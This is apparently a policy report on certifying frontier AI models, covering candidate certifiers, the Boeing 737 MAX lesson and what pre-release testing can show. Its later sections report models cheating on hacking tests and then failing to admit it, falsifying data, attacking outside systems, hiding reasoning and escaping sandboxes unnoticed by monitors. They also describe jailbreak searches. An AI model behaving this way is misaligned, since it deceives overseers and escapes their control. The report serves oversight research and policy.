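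| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | Under the Code, with exceptions | No approval needed | European Commission, normally after release | No deadline for approval | Mostly not, if purely internal |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Yes, for public services | Yes, in practice | Internet regulator | Service stays closed | No |

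## Who certifies, and whether they know enough

The bills before Congress would assign the examination of models to the NSA, other government evaluators or federally licensed private firms. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the AI industry would mostly pay for. Whichever body examines the flaw-finding model must be able to tell whether the developer has described it correctly. No body has yet shown that it could do this for every frontier release.

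### Government agencies

The obvious candidate to certify in the United States is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work on a larger scale.

A government agency has the easiest access to secrets. If the intelligence services know which power-station controls a foreign army is trying to break into, a tester with a security clearance can check whether the flaw-finding model could break into them too. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) expects CAISI to use such information more easily than a private firm would.

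Governments pay much less than AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had roughly 100 employees, many of whom had turned down packages worth millions. Low pay has therefore not prevented Britain from building a capable team, though a team that depends on public spirit may be hard to expand.

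Sexton also worries about speed, since new models appear every few months while the FDA can take years to decide. But the British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A body with the power to refuse release would probably need longer, because developers would contest its findings.

CAISI has had a turbulent year. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and then appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre fired one director within days of hiring, has had only an acting head since Fall left, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency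 officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but it could also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress.

The centre's expertise has had little influence on government decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

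### Licensed private firms

No IVO has a licence yet, because the law that would create them has not passed. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects IVOs to attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. They could pay market salaries and recover the cost in fees, which would also have to cover their computing. Reviews would probably be quick, because a firm known for being slow would lose clients. Their thoroughness would depend on the firm's incentives, since the developer chooses and pays it.

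A private firm is less closely tied to the White House than CAISI is, but the Commerce Department would grant the firm's licence and could revoke it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also decide whether to act on a warning. Sexton concludes that this still exposes enforcement to politics.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American brokerage firms it regulates under federal supervision. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of its money so that it could afford first-rate staff and large-scale testing.

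The body would set score thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, as well as signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

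This second stage would be a check before release. The essay encourages good security and staff vetting inside the company but proposes no certificate for internal use, so it closely matches the two-part rule in that respect. However, it allows for the body to coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger grew serious enough.

The proposal doesn't say who would decide that the voluntary stage had succeeded. If the developers had a say, they could keep finding faults in the procedure for years. The certifying body would also develop its first tests in consultation with the developers, and write its own secret tests only later. Until then, a developer could train a model to do well on tests it had helped design.

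The proposal was popular with the companies it would regulate. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman supported it (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within three days, the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). But the September accord did not create such a body.

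| | Government agency | Licensed private firm | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | About 100 at the British institute in May 2026 | No licensed firms yet; would hire from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes | None yet; could borrow engineers from developers |
| Pay | Public scales with supplements | Market rates | High enough to compete, if industry pays |
| Computing power | Whatever the legislature funds | Whatever fees cover | Potentially large |
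| Classified knowledge | Most direct | Needs clearances and an agency's cooperation | Through federal agencies and National Laboratories |
| Speed | Days for the British institute, years for some drug reviews | Probably fast, since clients can leave | Up to 30 days |
| Political pressure | Direct | Through the licence and the Commerce Secretary | Less direct, but dependent on its funders |

### What a certifier has to know

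A certifier can be expert in one respect and ignorant in another, so "expertise" is easier to check in parts.

The certifier needs to understand the threat. A machine-learning engineer can see that the flaw-finding model has broken into a practice network, but only someone who has defended hospitals can say whether the same attack would shut down a real hospital. Biology is harder still, because a recipe that looks complete on paper may fail in a laboratory for reasons that only a specialist would notice. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with departments that have this knowledge, such as Energy and Homeland Security. The British institute recruits partly from the intelligence agencies. To check a certifier's expertise, an outsider can ask who wrote the test questions and who marked the answers.

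Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, is a separate skill. The New York Times watched British testers ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. For an autonomous model, testers also have to build good scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Then they must read long records of its work to find out whether the model failed or the test was faulty.

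Computing power matters as much as skill. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). With $10,000 to spend, a certifier might see the flaw-finding model fail to break into a target that a criminal group with $1 million could breach. The certifier should therefore publish how much time and computing it used, and say whether it ever got a model to do more than the developer had.

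To judge safeguards, a certifier has to know the developer's own systems, including how the company monitors accounts, which version of a filter will be running on the day of sale, and who can turn it off. The British institute gets no information about how companies train their leading models. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser of the federal standards institute, note that testers today get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An IVO would have better access because the FRONTIER Act would give it a legal right to examine the company's operations and records. Congress could give a government agency the same right.

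Finally, the certifier needs enough people. Suppose that five developers each release six new or heavily modified models a year, and that each examination takes 20 specialists a month. That is 600 months of work a year, which would occupy 50 people full time and leave them no time to build new tests. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so these 50 would cost $17.5 million, more than CAISI's entire budget. If three developers each wanted to release a model in the same month, the certifier would need 60 specialists at once.

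### Present capacity

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and a federal technology fund lent another $10 million over 2025 and 2026, for a total of about $15 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates the cost of a much larger version, including high-security computing.

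| Body or proposal | Money |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million |
| The president's request for CAISI, 2027 | $27 million |
| A basic CAISI, by the Institute for Progress' estimate | $26 million a year |
| A fully equipped CAISI, by the same estimate | $84 million a year |
| An enlarged centre, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
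| CAISI under the June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act | $100 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, going by ABC News' comparison |

Sexton also asks for at least $100 million a year, and cites the conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the same figure. The British institute already spends about eight times CAISI's yearly appropriation. It has had £360 million in total government backing, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million.

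Even $84 million may be too little for a certifier. The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of a centre that measures and advises, but a certifier would also have to repeat tests, write up its reasons and defend its refusals. The estimate assumes that most tests can run for years before they need major changes, whereas Hassabis wants to update them perhaps every quarter. If he is right about how fast tests go out of date, the certifier would have to keep paying to build new ones. The estimate also sets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million a year, which looks low given the British warning about cheap tests.

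The more of the work one body has to do, the fewer organizations could do it. Besides Britain and the United States, The New York Times lists seven countries with similar institutes: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Private groups mostly specialize. METR measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio concentrates on biology. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. A law could license five firms in a year, but they would recruit from the same small group of people.

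### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had decades of experience and a large technical staff when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which about 1,500 of its staff could check designs and make findings on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Delegation is sensible because the engineers who design a wing know it better than a visiting official can, and an agency that checked everything itself would need a workforce to match the company's.

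The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first design worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly. On both fatal flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

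The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Those officials still had the milder version in mind when the agency agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also did not pass on the result of a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. House Transportation Committee investigators found that some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the simulator result and had not reported it.

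An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing's documents described parts of the system in different places, with no assessment of it as a whole. The House committee's report of September 2020 blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in general. Both accounts can be true, because under those procedures the FAA relied on Boeing to point out what was new and important.

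Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees' contacts with the agency. The FAA may still delegate, but it may not delegate findings on new, safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

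An AI certifier could easily end up in the FAA's position. The company with the flaw-finding model might describe a feature that lets the model run unattended for an hour, then, after the examiners have written their plan, extend the limit to a week. One examiner might hear about the change while the person judging the safeguards does not. A certification requirement could borrow two rules from the 2020 Act. The developer would have to report every important change during the review, and the certifier could not rely on the developer's tests of a new capability until it understood them.

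Certifying AI is harder than certifying aircraft in two ways. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS would do, so a duty to disclose would have helped, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do. The FAA also had long-established standards and accident records to work with, and AI has little of either. However, an AI certifier can experiment more easily. The FAA could not build its own 737 to test, while anyone with access to a model can attack it thousands of times in an afternoon. The British testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined without knowing how its developer trained it. An AI certifier therefore depends less on the developer to learn what a model does, and more to learn the details of safeguards and internal controls.

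### Government testers or competing private firms

Industry leaders disagree about who should have the final say. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay and a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the start. Hassabis would start with the voluntary industry body, though he told the Los Angeles Times that the two plans were "very compatible". King backs the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers, with the Commerce Department stepping in only during emergencies.

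King's main argument is that private verifiers can offer industry salaries to hire the people who understand frontier models, most of whom work in industry. Several firms would try different methods, and the good ones would build up a record. Commerce could take away the licence of any firm that did shoddy work. The idea goes back to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

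The best reply is that someone in government still has to recognize shoddy work. An official who cannot test the flaw-finding model cannot tell a careful report on it from a careless one, and would learn which firm was careless only after an attack. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives this task to the Under Secretary but authorizes no budget for the office and no special power to hire technical experts at higher pay. The June draft gave CAISI both. Competition would not provide a second opinion either, because each developer could satisfy the law by hiring only one IVO.

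Supporters of government testing point out that an agency can use classified knowledge, has no clients to lose and can make a single decision that the public can hold it responsible for. Nguyen and colleagues add that whoever tests every laboratory's unreleased models will become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some findings will themselves be secrets. These are good reasons to keep at least the weapons tests within government or under its protection.

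CAISI's recent history is the best argument against making one agency the only certifier. An administration can replace an agency's director, move its senior staff and stop its publications within a few months, and no one else could certify in the meantime. CAISI still has no basis in statute. Legislation would give it some protection, though it wouldn't ensure that a president appoints a competent director. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in statute.

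The two sides agree on the need to fund CAISI. King wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical capacity, and Sexton, who would accept either kind of certifier, says that both depend on a properly funded CAISI. The most convincing arrangement would have government specialists write and run the weapons tests, private firms examine the developer's systems and safeguards, and the government repeat a sample of the firms' work. That would need far more public money than CAISI has now. It would also divide knowledge of each model among several offices, as at the FAA, so one named person would have to see all of it before the certification decision.

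### Signs that a certifier is out of its depth

Outsiders will rarely see the confidential evidence, but they can find some signs of trouble in published reports, job advertisements and release dates. A single sign may have an innocent explanation.

- The certifier's reports contain the same tests and results as the developer's own, and they never mention a capability or a weakness that the developer had missed.
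- A report says that testers failed to get dangerous help from the model but omits how long they tried, how much computing they used and what tools the model had.
- Nobody on the staff has worked in the relevant field. A team of programmers may be able to certify the flaw-finding model, but it should not be judging whether a model can help make a virus.
- After a year or two, developers still write most of the tests or have to explain the results to the examiners.
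- The version on sale differs from the version in the certificate, and the certifier cannot say what changed.
- When outsiders break the safeguards soon after release, the certifier cannot say whether it had tried the same method. The break itself proves less, since good testers have found gaps in every leading model.
- Examinations take the same time however new the model is, or they regularly run out of time and end in default approval.
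- Senior posts stay empty, specialists leave faster than new ones arrive, or the certifier stops publishing without giving a reason.

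## What a certifier can find out by testing a model

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability far more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks one. If the flaw-finding model breaks into a well-defended practice network once, the certifier knows that it can. If it fails a hundred times, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have prompted it poorly, stopped too early or used a version that was holding back. This is a problem for certification because a certifier passes a model when testers have failed to find either a dangerous capability or a way past the safeguards around it.

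An examiner has to get access to the model, draw out the capability, compare it with a danger threshold, test the safeguards and judge what the results show about real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests before a release in September, covers all of this in unusual detail. It includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from the private testers Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. A certifier would do much the same work as these testers, although they were not certifying Astra.

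### Getting access

At a minimum, a developer can let testers query the finished product as a customer would, with its filters on. Testers can then check whether the safeguards hold against the attacks they try. But if the flaw-finding model refuses to attack a network, they do not learn whether it is capable of doing so.

A certifier can fill that gap by testing a version of the model without safeguards, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". The results show roughly what a criminal could get by finding a way past the safeguards, or by stealing the weights and training the model not to refuse.

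Testers also learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The raw text can show that the model misread the task, cheated, or thought the task was a test. Summaries are a poor substitute for the raw text. When AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks with Astra through the ordinary interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

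Internal records cover things a certifier can't learn by querying the model, such as unpublished test results, details of training, and incidents among staff who already use it. Even written answers can help. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a checklist that OpenAI filled in about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. With the weights, a certifier could also retrain the flaw-finding model on attack exercises to see how much it improves. Interviews with staff could show who can switch off a filter.

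METR's recent work at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access adds. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing the people who build the models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the released models, because the estimate drew on scores from three better, unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The work also took longer than the 60-day maximum that the American AI Security Act would allow.

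Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out deception by the company about something important, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A certification requirement that took effect now would therefore depend partly on the developer's honesty.

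Non-disclosure agreements can also limit what examiners publish. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any based on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

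| Examiner and subject | Time and access | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final version, version without safeguards, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | How long a software task the model can complete |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Raw reasoning; too little time to finish the monitoring tests that involve long tasks | Whether the model would get past monitors in practice |
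| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days with a near-final version, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | Whether little misbehaviour in tests means little misbehaviour in use |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Versions with and without safeguards | Whether the model's best answer on a test of biosecurity controls would work in practice |
| METR, Anthropic's internal research | 11 weeks with test scores, training information and staff | How large the speed-up is, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times |

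### Drawing out the capability

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. The model answered 63% correctly and refused to answer many of the rest. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the company's warning threshold of 80%.

A helpful-only version avoids this problem, but it is a slightly different model and can do worse. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is right when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

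A certifier can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests on two simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. No earlier model had completed the industrial attack. If the model's true success rate on that attack was 30%, a certifier that made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

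Cheating can distort a score in the other direction. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking exercises that require finding a hidden string of text. All five broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched for answers online and some attacked systems outside the exercise. Asking the models afterwards was of limited use because they described their own conduct as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

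With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating ruined the measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Everything depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
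| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing a programming assistant should count it as failure. But if the flaw-finding model breaks into the test software and steals the answer, it has carried out a successful attack, and a certifier that scored this as a failure would miss the skill it was testing for.

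### Comparing the result with a threshold

A certifier can learn little from a score without comparing it with a level that would be dangerous. In biology, OpenAI mostly compares its models' scores with those of human experts. On a set of 322 virology problems, Astra scored 56%, while an expert at roughly the 80th percentile scores 31%. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra passed the thresholds on three of four such tests, so the company treated it as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known threat.

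It was harder to test whether Astra could help an expert create a new threat, because nobody can safely ask a model to do that and then check the result. OpenAI instead used four harmless stand-ins, including predictions about unpublished laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI concedes that the right threshold was difficult to set for three of the four, and it drew partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A low score on a stand-in is also weaker evidence than a low score on the real task.

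An outside examiner can repeat the developer's tests, check their design or run its own. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests repeating mainly the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, since full replication is expensive and models vary from run to run. An examiner checking a test's design might ask whether questions about germs measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. This check can expose a bad test but not a mistake in running it.

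Independent tests can lead to quite different conclusions. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A certifier with only these results could reasonably have placed Astra below Critical.

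OpenAI's own specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI classified the model as Critical. These results are compatible with Irregular's because the targets and tools differed, but only OpenAI's tests established that Astra had the capability.

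Tests can also become too easy to measure the limits of a model's abilities. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited cyber suite, so it could no longer show how much more they could do. A model can also score highly by recalling its training data. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the training data included some of them. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

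### Testing the safeguards

Once the certifier knows that the flaw-finding model can attack a network, it has to find out whether customers could make the model do so. It tests the model together with its filters and monitoring. It also checks that these safeguards don't interfere with legitimate use, because a model that refused every request would pass a test that only measured misuse.

SecureBio did both with Astra. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95% of harmless ones, down from 99%. The 17% of bad requests it didn't refuse is not a direct measure of danger, because some of those answers would help an attacker much more than others.

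Most attention goes to jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and especially to "universal" ones that work for many requests. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, although they may not all have met the same criteria. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. One part of it used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, for about 200,000 hours, or 23 years. OpenAI then added protections against the techniques it had found. An outside certifier with a smaller budget and less access might have missed these jailbreaks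 and reported in good faith that it had found none.

For this reason, reporting how much work an attack took is more useful than reporting whether the safeguards "held". According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. This is real progress and would deter a casual troublemaker, but a criminal group can spend several hours or several weeks on an attack. The estimate also covers only techniques that the testers knew or invented, so it gives no assurance that the safeguards will withstand one invented after release.

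### What a clean record proves

Suppose the certifier tries to get harmful help from the flaw-finding model many times and never succeeds. Simple statistics give the best guarantee this could offer. Let p be the probability that the safeguards fail on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record:

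(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the certifier can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. It would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower that bound to one in a million.

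For example, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. Under the rule, the upper bound on the falsification rate with the explanation is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. This is a strong result by the standards of the field, but if customers ran a million such tasks a day, it would still be compatible with 150 falsifications a day.

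The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 300 trials consist of 30 questions asked ten times each, they may provide little more information than 30 trials would, in which case the calculation should give about 3/30, or 10%. Certifiers can reduce this problem by writing more varied questions.

Attackers do not pick their requests at random, so the assumption fails for them however many questions the certifier asks. Suppose that one phrasing in ten million gets past the flaw-finding model's filters. A certifier that tried 3 million random phrasings would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and could then report an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. But an attacker who finds the phrasing, perhaps by learning from each refusal, can post it online, where anyone can copy it and have it work every time.

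Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker learns nothing from failures. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Test results are therefore better stated for a given number of attempts. The testing firm Gray Swan did this when it hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time with Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 3/n rule remains useful for accidents and unprovoked misbehaviour, but for deliberate misuse the certifier needs an estimate of the attacker's effort.

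### From the test to real use

Even an accurate test result may not predict how a model will perform outside the test. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that its cyber results do not show how models would perform against company networks with active defences. A real security team might notice the flaw-finding model halfway through an attack and shut it out, but a real attacker could have better tools, more time and a human expert to help when the model gets stuck. The certifier has to judge which of these differences matters more, and will seldom have much data.

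Behaviour is harder to extrapolate than skill, since small changes in a situation can alter it. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether the model would attack outside parties to complete its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500, so a certifier that tried only the clearer wording would have thought the problem rare.

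OpenAI had tested for something similar and found the opposite ranking. It planted tempting targets outside the assigned task in very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of runs and Astra in none. Both sets of results may be correct, because the situations differed. But a certifier that only repeated OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra behaved better. This is a good reason to give the certifier the freedom and time to design its own tests.

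AISI could not say what Astra would do on real networks. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly concluded that they do not exist, the result is much less alarming. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

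More realistic tests would help, but they can also do harm. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. A certifier in the same position would have had to delay its decisions for weeks or make them without its most informative tests. Under default approval, models could have gone on sale in the meantime.

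### Models that are harder to examine

Newer models more often recognize a test, or at least write that they do. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41% of Astra's samples and 28% of those from the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 51%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given how much awareness the model showed and how little time there was for testing.

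Knowing that it is being tested may not change what a model does. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor flagged about half as many serious problems with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if models write down their suspicions.

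A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide for certifiers. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit before release. A follow-up study in December tracked monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on the institute's own pre-release tests.

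One of those tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results as the time a strong competition student would need. Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six. In September, AISI had estimated 31 minutes for Astra and cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a tester who reads its written reasoning may miss the important part.

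AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in under 15% of such runs, and the newest model tested, code-named Derwent, did so in 32%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

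Models have also quickly gained control over what their reasoning shows. When AISI asked models to follow a given constraint while reasoning, Astra did so in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though control weakened over long stretches of reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a similar test of 13 older models in March, in which the best score was about 15%.

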